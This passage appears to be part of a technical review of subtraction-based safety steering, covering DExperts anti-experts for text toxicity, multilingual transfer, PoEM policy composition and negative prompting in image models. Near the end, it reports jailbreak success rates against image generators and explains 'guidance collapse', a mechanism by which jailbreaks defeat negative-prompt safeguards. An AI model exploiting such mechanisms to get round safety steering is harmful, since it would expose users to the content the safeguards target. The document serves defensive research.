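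The table shows toxicity probabilities, as scored by Perspective. All the steered results use anti-only subtraction.

| Model | α | Known groups, alone | Known groups, steered | Disabled people, alone | Disabled people, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 1.8 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

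On every model, toxicity fell proportionally at least as much for the new category as for the known categories. On LLaMA2-7B, it fell by 48 percent for disabled people and 38 percent for the known categories. Each model used the same α for both, so the same subtraction strength also worked for the new category.

The same α did not suit every model. At α = 1.8, perplexity rose from 17 to 69 on GPT-2 XL but only to about 26 on OPT-6.7B, which is why GPT-2 XL was given an α of 0.1. Falcon's toxicity fell sharply, but its perplexity more than doubled. The researchers did not check whether the steered models could still write harmless sentences about disabled people, so some of the reduction in toxicity may have come from changing the subject, which would be over-suppression.

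Shao and colleagues ran DExperts with the same split of groups and found a similar pattern. On LLaMA2-7B, toxicity probability fell by 24 percent for known groups and 35 percent for disabled people.

Shao and colleagues' own soft rule, which they used to rewrite GPT-2 XL's training posts, transferred less well. Compared with rewriting by prompt alone, it lowered toxicity by 46 percent for known groups but by only 24 percent for disabled people (from 0.38 to 0.29). Here the effect had to pass through a second model, which had never seen a rewritten post about disability. They also caution that their split tests a new category of hate rather than text from a completely different source.

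### Hate without slurs

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, the May 2026 replication of DExperts, tested the method on a different style of harm. It steered GPT-2 Small at α = 1.5 with the expert and anti-expert from Liu and colleagues. On ordinary sentence beginnings, steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2 percent to zero. On ToxiGen prompts, 1.5 percent of the steered continuations were toxic.

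The failures included stereotypes presented as facts or statistics, coded language, and compliments that implied an insult. The researchers suggest that the anti-expert was trained mainly on openly abusive comments, with too little implicit hate. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because it did not test GPT-2 Small on ToxiGen without subtraction. With subtraction, the model wrote toxic text after 1.5 percent of the prompts, which would be an 85 percent reduction if the plain model's rate was 10 percent, but no reduction if that rate was also 1.5 percent.

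The results in *UniDetox* give only a rough idea of the missing number. GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability of 0.41 on known groups implies that at least 2 percent of its individual continuations were toxic. But GPT-2 XL is a larger model, and the prompts were different.

Other differences also make the gap between 0 and 1.5 percent hard to interpret:

- **Scoring.** Perspective is poor at detecting implicit hate, so the true failure rate on ToxiGen may be much higher. Its bias against identity words also means that some of the flagged continuations may be harmless.
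- **Length.** The ToxiGen continuations could run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which gave them more chances to turn toxic.
- **Repetition.** The penalty on repeated words is missing from the settings listed for the unsteered run. This may have contributed to the fall from 4.2 percent to zero.

The replication also found that a steered continuation took 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen, compared with 2.0 seconds on ordinary prompts. Longer continuations explain most of the difference, because DExperts does essentially the same computation for every token. If 20 tokens take 2 seconds, 30 should take about 3. The researchers instead interpret the extra time as the method needing more computation on difficult prompts and still failing.

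The comparison in *UniDetox* is better evidence that subtraction can reduce toxicity after implicitly hateful prompts, because it used ToxiGen and included unsteered models. However, its anti-experts were trained on hateful statements about social groups, such as "Women have no backbones", which are closer in style to ToxiGen than typical abusive comments. A developer who expects implicit hate would probably get better results by training the anti-expert on similar examples.

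*CausalDetox* (2026) reports related evidence from activation steering. Steering directions calculated from ToxiGen also reduced toxicity on a different collection of implicit hate. So what a model learns from one set of implicit hate can apply to another, at least with that method.

### New languages

Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested DExperts in nine languages in *From One to Many*. They used mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and trained one expert and one anti-expert on comments in several languages. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 600 translated sentences, took the highest Perspective score in each set of 25, and averaged these scores. They reported the percentage reduction in each language because Perspective's scores are not comparable across languages.

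In six languages with plenty of training text, DExperts lowered this score by an average of 28 percent, with reductions ranging from 16 percent in Portuguese to 44 percent in Russian. The reduction was only about 12 percent in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, which have less text available. For those three languages, the researchers had translated the training comments from English.

The anti-expert's training data included all of these languages, so the results do not show what happens in a language it has never seen. But one comparison suggests that some of what it learns about harm in one language transfers to others. At first, every language had translations of the same 3,000 toxic comments. When Pozzobon and colleagues instead translated a different 3,000 into each language, the reduction in Arabic, Hindi and Korean rose from 12 to 43 percent. Each language still had the same number of comments,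 so the improvement probably came from what the anti-expert had learned in the other languages.

The team also added languages to the training data one at a time and measured the effect on all the others. DExperts showed stronger effects across languages than *Goodtriever*, the method that uses searchable stores of text, but its results depended more on the order in which languages were added. Changing the order altered the average toxicity score for a language by 0.10 with DExperts and 0.03 with *Goodtriever*. The measure combines languages already in the training data with those not yet added, so it does not show the effect on unseen languages separately.

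For chat models, the nearest evidence again comes from activation steering. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in languages with plenty of online text, but 43.9 percent in languages with little, such as Swahili and Yoruba.

The researchers calculated a direction in each model's activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in the well-resourced languages. The same direction separated them well in most of the low-resource languages, but harmful requests scored lower on it. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, though it had to be added more strongly for the low-resource languages. A few labelled examples in the target language often helped to set a better threshold for calling a request harmful.

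If anti-experts behave similarly, they may detect harm in a new language but still be too weak at the old α. This is only a possibility, because Aziz and colleagues did not test subtraction. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls the lack of good multilingual experts a bottleneck. A common workaround is to translate a text into English, remove the toxicity and translate it back, but this can change the meaning.

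### Predicting a policy for a new goal

All of these tests measure transfer only after building the steered system. Hamidieh and colleagues tried to predict it. Their method, PoEM, estimates the policy that training on a new reward would produce by combining policies already trained on other rewards. It works in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each of a set of prompts, and score them with the new reward. About 100 prompts were enough in their tests.
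2. Calculate every answer's log-ratio under each existing policy. Then subtract each prompt's average from both the scores and the log-ratios, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would not change the best policy.
3. Find the weights for which the weighted sum of the log-ratios best predicts the scores.
4. At each token, add that weighted sum to the starting model's log-probabilities.

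Hamidieh and colleagues then trained a policy on the new reward and compared it with the prediction. They measured recovery, which is the composed policy's gain in reward as a share of the trained policy's gain. They also measured the KL divergence between the two policies' predictions.

Most of the policies started from Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model. The team trained 20 of them on text properties that a program can calculate, such as formality, readability and varied vocabulary, using the policies' own answers. Another 20 learned the same properties from fixed pairs of answers ranked by the reward. Other groups trained on reward models.

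When the new reward was a weighted mix of the old ones, composition worked well, as the identity for whole answers predicts. Policies trained on reward models recovered 78 to 108 percent of the gain. Policies trained on text properties recovered 83 to 100 percent, but only after the researchers raised the overall strength to make up for log-ratios partly canceling when averaged.

One group consisted of two policies, one trained for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. About half of the training prompts were harmful requests. The researchers combined the policies in three proportions, with equal weights, 75 percent helpfulness, and 75 percent harmlessness. The median error was 7 percent of the trained policy's gain with weights fitted by the method and 22 percent with the true weights. In all three cases, the composed policy's predictions were closer to the trained policy's than the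 starting model's were.

The two baselines were picking the best of several answers from the starting model and using a single trained policy. They did about as well on reward, and their errors were also 7 and 22 percent. So in this test, composition helped more with resembling the trained policy than with scoring higher.

PoEM combines predictions token by token. To check whether this limited its accuracy, Hamidieh and colleagues reweighted the samples for three mixed rewards to approximate the exact composition of whole answers. The reweighted samples were further from the trained policy in all six settings, so combining predictions by token did not visibly reduce accuracy, at least in these tests.

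### Coverage and missing directions

Composition is harder when the new reward is not a mix of the old ones. Before generating anything, PoEM calculates a coverage score on prompts that it did not use to fit the weights:

coverage = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared scores)

The scores here are the centred ones from step 2. A coverage of 1 means the existing log-ratios predict the new reward perfectly, and 0 means they do no better than guessing each prompt's average.

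The team held out each of 50 policies in turn and tried to predict it from the others in its group. For the text properties, they counted a reward as covered if it scored above 0.3. For ten policies trained on public reward models, they used a variant of the score and split the group at its median. The table shows the median results, where a distance of 1 means the composed policy is as far from the trained policy as the starting model is.

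| Group | Recovery, covered | Recovery, not covered | Distance, covered | Distance, not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text properties, own answers | 55% | 22% | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Text properties, fixed pairs | 69% | 29% | 1.28 | 2.01 |
| Public reward models | 60% | 43% | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Hamidieh and colleagues counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. Of the 23 covered predictions, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 others. The three covered predictions that failed were all for policies trained on fixed pairs.

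This makes coverage a useful warning, though the standard is lenient, since a covered prediction could miss nearly half of the intended change and still pass. The 0.3 threshold also does not work everywhere. In a separate group of four reward models, coverage was below 0.12, but the composed policies recovered 56 to 83 percent of the gain because the reward models largely agreed.

Raising the strength did not make up for low coverage. Among the policies that learned text properties from their own answers, raising it from 0.5 to 2 increased median recovery from 18 to 64 percent for covered rewards. For the other rewards, median recovery reached only 26 percent. A weighted sum of log-ratios can move the model only in the directions those log-ratios already contain, and raising the strength does not add new ones.

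A higher score can hide this problem. For the less-covered half of the public reward models, the researchers chose the best strength for each reward by comparing the results with the trained policy. Recovery rose to 67 percent, but the composed policy earned the reward in a different way from the trained policy, and its distance from that policy rose to 2.04, twice that of the starting model.

In the group of ten trained policies, the log-ratios of nine explained a median of 88 percent of the variation in the tenth's log-ratio, while nine reward models explained only 50 percent of the variation in the tenth reward. Training on different goals apparently changes a model in similar ways, so subtracting an anti-expert might reduce harms beyond the one it was trained on.

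How closely the goals are related still matters. Five policies trained on small reward models recovered all of the gain from training on a large reward model of the same family, which had learned from the same preference data. Nine policies trained on reward models from other groups recovered 60 percent.

### What PoEM does not test

PoEM never subtracts a policy trained on harm. In the harmlessness test, the harmlessness policy was an expert with a positive weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. When the method fitted the weights itself, it either penalised negative weights or ruled them out. At strengths above 1 it in effect subtracts the starting model, which is not a policy trained on harm.

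The difference matters because subtracting a harm-seeking policy relies on the probabilities that policy assigns to harmless answers, which it rarely generates. PoEM's experiments don't show whether those probabilities are good enough. They also kept the training prompts the same within each comparison and used models far smaller than current chatbots.

Coverage is also an average, so it can miss rare harms. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that an answer missing from the sample can have a large effect on the policy without changing the coverage score. If one answer in a thousand contains an unfamiliar kind of harm, a sample of 600 answers has a 55 percent chance of including no such answer. Coverage would then be the same whether or not the existing policies could penalise that harm.

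A developer could still calculate coverage for an already identified harm to see whether an existing anti-expert is likely to handle it. This requires a way to score answers for that harm, and it doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of.

### Harm spread over many actions

An agent's harmful plan is hard to remove with a fixed strength α, even if the anti-expert can predict the plan. If one plan in a thousand is harmful, and each action is twice as likely in a harmful plan as in a harmless one, the odds of harm start at about 0.001 and double after every action, reaching about 1 after ten. Exact removal sets the strength equal to these odds. A fixed strength of 1 would interfere with ordinary work from the beginning, while a fixed strength of 0.001 would have almost no effect when the plan was nearly complete.

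None of the experiments described here tested this. The DExperts replication stopped after 20 or 30 tokens, and the multilingual tests measured single continuations or answers. PoEM includes a tool-calling task, but it rewards choosing the right tool and parameters and keeping the reasoning short. Liang and colleagues did subtract a policy trained to fail, but they measured only accuracy and formatting when their model used tools.

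## Parallel evidence from image generation

People have subtracted unwanted content from pictures far more often than from text. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, call negative prompts arguably the most widely used way to steer image generators while they run. Most of these generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with random noise, and a neural network predicts how much of each part is noise. The program removes a little of the predicted noise and repeats this, often 20 to 50 times, until a picture remains. The network's prediction also depends on a text prompt. With a negative prompt, the network makes another prediction for a description of what the user doesn't want, and the program combines the two at every step:

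prompt + α × (prompt − negative)

This is anti-only subtraction applied to predicted noise instead of logits. The predicted noise is a rescaled slope of the noisy picture's log-probability, so subtracting one noise prediction from another subtracts log-probabilities, as subtracting logits does.

### An easy case

Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026), in *Energy Generative Modeling*, tested subtraction on points in a plane. Their models assign each point an energy, and a point's probability is proportional to e raised to minus its energy. They trained model A on four clusters centred on the corners of a square, at (±3, ±3), and model B on four clusters centred on the axes, 4 units from the middle. Without further training, they sampled from

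energy of B − 0.35 × energy of A

Of 5,000 samples, 4,973 fell within 1.5 units of a B centre and none fell within 1.5 units of an A centre.

Subtraction is easy here because the clusters are well separated. The nearest A and B centres are 3.2 units apart, so subtraction never has to remove anything the wanted model is likely to produce. Even before subtraction, model B had no cluster near the A centres, so it might have done about as well alone, but Wang and colleagues give no count for that. Harmful and harmless text overlap much more, since sentences of both kinds can begin with "he grabbed her".

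Even here, subtraction should push the wanted clusters outwards. If all the clusters are equally wide and both models are perfect, the formula moves a B centre outwards from 4 units to about 4.5, a shift too small to detect with the 1.5-unit tolerance. A coefficient of 0.8 would move it to 8.

### Negative prompts that come too early or too late

A negative prompt can add what it is supposed to remove. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied this in Stable Diffusion 2, a public image generator, using 30 steps per picture. They tracked which part of the picture the network associated with each word. The network linked "glasses" to a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt. The predictions from the two prompts influence each other only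 through the changing picture, so the negative prompt can't target the glasses until a face begins to appear.

Ban and colleagues think removal then works by cancellation, with the negative prediction containing the same half-formed object in the same place, so that subtracting it erases the object. In a successful example, the negative prompt began to act on a potted plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed example, it did not act on the right area until step 8, when the object was almost complete.

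A negative prompt applied before an object starts to form has nothing to cancel, and it can make the object appear. When Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, the finished picture contained glasses, which it didn't without the negative prompt. Their explanation is that subtracting a glasses-shaped pattern from a plain background leaves a glasses-shaped mark, much as adding one would. The network then turns the mark into a realistic object, and continues to do so after the negative prompt ends because its predictions change little from one step to the next. Ban and colleagues recommend starting the negative prompt in the middle steps, which also preserves more of the background. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) deliberately uses the same effects to produce unusual designs.

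Fast image models, which finish in one to eight steps, leave little time for cancellation. Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, tried to keep a lake out of a winter landscape in four steps. The lake remained, and the colours were badly oversaturated. (Such models usually run without any guidance, so the small number of steps may not be the only cause.)

Negative prompts fail in slower models too. Guo and Du had ChatGPT write 200 difficult requests for objects without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels. Ordinary negative prompts in slower models scored only 0.300 out of 1 for leaving the part out. Guo and Du's method, which varies the negative prompt's strength across the picture, scored up to 0.545 in fast models. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows two other generators drawing gorillas and pink elephants despite negative prompts that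 named them. However, the positive prompts also mentioned the animals, to say that they "cannot be seen anywhere", and image models handle such negations poorly.

### Tying strength to the evidence

Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG), which Koulischer and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the fixed α with a strength that changes at every step:

prompt + λ × P / (1 − P) × (prompt − negative)

P is the estimated probability that the picture will contain the unwanted concept, given its current noisy state, and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, the strength equals the odds of unwanted content, as in exact removal. The program sets P to an assumed prior, then after each step multiplies it by the ratio of that step's probability under the negative prediction to its probability under the ordinary one. If the prior is 0.1, the strength starts at only 0.11, so the method steers weakly in the early steps,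 when negative prompts can backfire.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, accept that DNG suits models that draw from a fixed list of classes, but make three criticisms of its use with free-form prompts:

- **Unstable odds.** When P is close to 1, a small error changes the strength enormously. At 0.98 the odds are 49, and at 0.99 they are 99.
- **No clear alternative.** "Not violent" does not describe a single kind of picture, which makes P hard to estimate. In their tests P tended to stay moderate, and the method did little until they raised a setting called the temperature.
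- **The wrong comparison.** If the prompt asks for a woman in a garden and the unwanted concept is nudity, the exact formula needs a prediction for garden scenes *with* nudity. DNG uses the prediction for nudity in general, which differs from the garden scene in many harmless ways.

Anti-experts trained on toxic comments have the same problem, since they also differ in harmless ways, and the fix is similar. Choi and colleagues subtract the difference between the negative prediction and the unconditional prediction, which the network makes without a prompt. The unconditional prediction acts as a matched expert.

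Their own method, Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), drops the probability and calculates a presence score from distances between predictions. At each step, the main ingredient is

‖prompt − unconditional‖² − ‖prompt − negative‖²

where the double bars mean the size of the difference. The result is large when the prompt leads the network far from a generic picture and close to the unwanted one. CRG adds up these values over the steps so far, with weights, and includes an estimate based on what the finished picture will look like. If the total is below a threshold τ, the program leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise it subtracts the negative-minus-unconditional difference, multiplied by

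(presence − τ) / (k × ‖negative − unconditional‖²)

The setting k controls the weight of the look-ahead estimate. The correction is the smallest change that brings the score down to τ, although Choi and colleagues found that multiplying it by a constant worked better. Its strength grows in proportion to how far the score exceeds τ, so it doesn't explode as the odds do. But the score is not a probability, and a user can't tell from τ how much unwanted content will remain.

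### How much they remove

Choi and colleagues tested these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with jailbreak prompts, which researchers had designed to make image models draw nudity despite safeguards. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three collections of prompts, as judged by an automatic detector. The last two columns come from 1,000 ordinary captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption (higher is better). FID measures how far a set of pictures is from a reference set. The reference set here is the same model's output without subtraction, so a low FID means that subtraction changed harmless pictures little.

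| Method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 85.4 | 65.5 | 94.9 | 31.10 | – |
| Fixed strength | 33.8 | 18.3 | 45.3 | 30.49 | 52 |
| DNG, temperature 1.5 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 30.79 | 56 |
| DNG, temperature 2.0 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 30.53 | 57 |
| CRG | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 30.85 | 36 |

Choi and colleagues rebuilt DNG with their repaired comparison, so all the steered rows in the table subtract the same difference. This makes the table a fairly clean test of how to set the strength of the subtraction. Adjusting the strength to the evidence removed more nudity than a fixed strength did on most of the collections, and CRG also changed harmless pictures much less.

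CRG's lead over DNG is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. That comparison used DNG at a temperature of 1.5. At 2.0, DNG nearly matched CRG on UnlearnAtk and let through only about half as many MMA-Diffusion attacks, though it still changed harmless pictures much more.

The advantage on harmless pictures also mostly disappeared on newer models. On SDXL, CRG and a fixed strength both had an FID of 44.8, although P4D attacks succeeded 6.0 percent of the time with CRG and 20.5 percent with the fixed strength. On Stable Diffusion 3, the FIDs were 35.5 with CRG and 35.8 with the fixed strength, and the attack success rates were 6.0 and 13.9 percent.

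Violence was harder to remove than nudity. With the negative prompt "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded", 25 to 30 percent of attacks still succeeded under CRG, compared with 35 to 40 percent under DNG and 63 to 76 percent under guidance at a fixed strength. Those five words cover only part of what people mean by violence, and the detector is based on a separate definition.

Choi and colleagues tested for over-suppression more directly by removing Van Gogh's style while trying to keep four other artists' styles. Thirty people chose the artist of each picture from five options, so guessing would be right about 20 percent of the time. CRG lowered recognition of Van Gogh from 83.7 to 25.9 percent, while recognition of the other artists stayed at about 80 percent. With DNG, recognition was 30.4 percent for Van Gogh and 72.4 percent for the others. CRG did less well when the AI model GPT-4o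 judged the same task, with recognition of the other artists falling from 90 to 78 percent.

### When the two predictions coincide

Many image programs write the negative-prompt rule in an equivalent form:

negative + s × (prompt − negative)

Jain and colleagues point out that if a jailbreak leads the network to predict the same thing for the prompt as for the negative prompt, the difference between the two predictions is zero. Only the negative prediction is left, so the program draws what the negative prompt was meant to exclude. They call this guidance collapse. When they measured the distance between the two predictions at each step, it was below 1.0 in 39 percent of cases for jailbreak prompts and 10 percent for harmless ones.

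Their repair, called unconditional anchoring, changes the first term:

unconditional + s × (prompt − negative)

When the two predictions coincide, the program now falls back on a generic picture. Jain and colleagues' full method, TraSCE, also adjusts the noisy picture to bring the predictions closer when they are already close. This adjustment deliberately causes a collapse, which is now harmless, and stops the jailbreak from steering the picture. The adjustment is negligible when the predictions are far apart.

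On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TraSCE cut the success rate of P4D attacks to 4.0 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for an ordinary negative prompt. For MMA-Diffusion attacks, the figures were 16.6 and 44.4 percent. On a set of prompts for violent pictures, an ordinary negative prompt lowered the rate only from 99.6 to 94.8 percent, while TraSCE lowered it to 50.0 percent.

Choi and colleagues got much worse results from TraSCE, with P4D attacks succeeding 29.1 percent of the time and MMA-Diffusion attacks 49.0 percent. Their detector had a higher threshold for calling an image unsafe, which should have made TraSCE look better. They also used a different negative prompt and perhaps an earlier version of the method. TraSCE's protection seems to depend heavily on its settings.

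TraSCE most clearly harmed other images when Jain and colleagues used it to remove whole classes of object. With prompts consisting of "Image of a" and the object's name, a classifier recognised the removed object only 0.06 percent of the time, but its accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2 to 55.8 percent. When the team suppressed nudity, images generated from COCO captions lost almost no quality. Prompts that differ only in the object probably produce similar predictions, which would trigger the adjustment by mistake. These prompts resemble XSTest's harmless look-alikes more than COCO's everyday scenes do.

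### Loss of variety

Strong guidance also makes an image model's pictures more alike. In November 2026, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived an exact solution for a simple case of ordinary guidance:

γ × prompt + (1 − γ) × unconditional

In their model, the pictures that fit a prompt form several clusters of equal width. A single bell curve of the same width represents the unconditional model, and its centre is equally far from every cluster. Raising γ above 1 moves each cluster further from that centre, which exaggerates the cluster's features. It also concentrates the output around the picture the model would produce if it started from all zeros instead of random noise. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that this concentration has a limit, however large γ becomes.

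They checked the prediction on real models using prompts that produce two outcomes about equally often, such as an animal facing left or right. As γ rose, the outcome seen in the zero-noise picture became more common, but some variety remained even at high γ.

The theorem does not cover negative prompts in general. It requires the subtracted distribution to be a single bell curve, as wide as each wanted cluster and equally far from all of them. An unwanted concept can have any width and usually lies off to one side. The theorem also assumes that γ is positive, which rules out using the formula to push away from the prompt itself. The limit applies only to concentration, so we can infer little from it about how far a negative prompt can distort a picture.

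### What carries over to text

Guidance collapse can also happen in language models. If a jailbreak makes a chat model answer as it would under the harmful negative prompt, the two sets of logits match and anti-only subtraction changes nothing. The paired rule in DExperts falls back on a separate base model, but that model also responds to the jailbreak. The closest equivalent of unconditional anchoring would be to fall back on a cautious model or a refusal, but none of the text experiments described here tested this as a remedy for collapse.

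The case for varying the strength also applies to text, where AdaCD's switching between adding and subtracting refusal already supports it. Language models have an advantage because they give the exact probability of each token under both prompts, while an image model has to infer such probabilities from noise predictions. Both kinds of model still need a starting estimate of how likely harm is. Language models can also use the plausibility cutoff, because they generate text by selecting from a list of tokens.

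Specific settings and schedules are much less likely to transfer. In *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Zheng and Maleki (2025) tried several guidance methods from image generation on a speech model, but they generally failed to improve it. A method adapted for speech made the output sound more like the target speaker in English, but not in Mandarin with the same model.

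The biggest difference from text generation is timing. A diffusion model can revise the whole picture at every step, so a negative prompt can still remove an unwanted object after it has started to form. An ordinary language model can't revise a token it has already generated. By the time an answer is recognisably harmful, it may already contain some of the harm, and the model generates its first words when there is least evidence about where they lead. AdaCD therefore intervenes mostly in the first few tokens, whereas Ban and colleagues advise against applying the negative prompt in the first few steps of a picture.

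Some text systems can undo earlier choices. Sequential Monte Carlo can discard a whole draft that has started to go wrong, if the user hasn't seen it yet. Text diffusion models also refine a whole sequence gradually, but adaptive subtraction in one of them did no better than a plain instruction.
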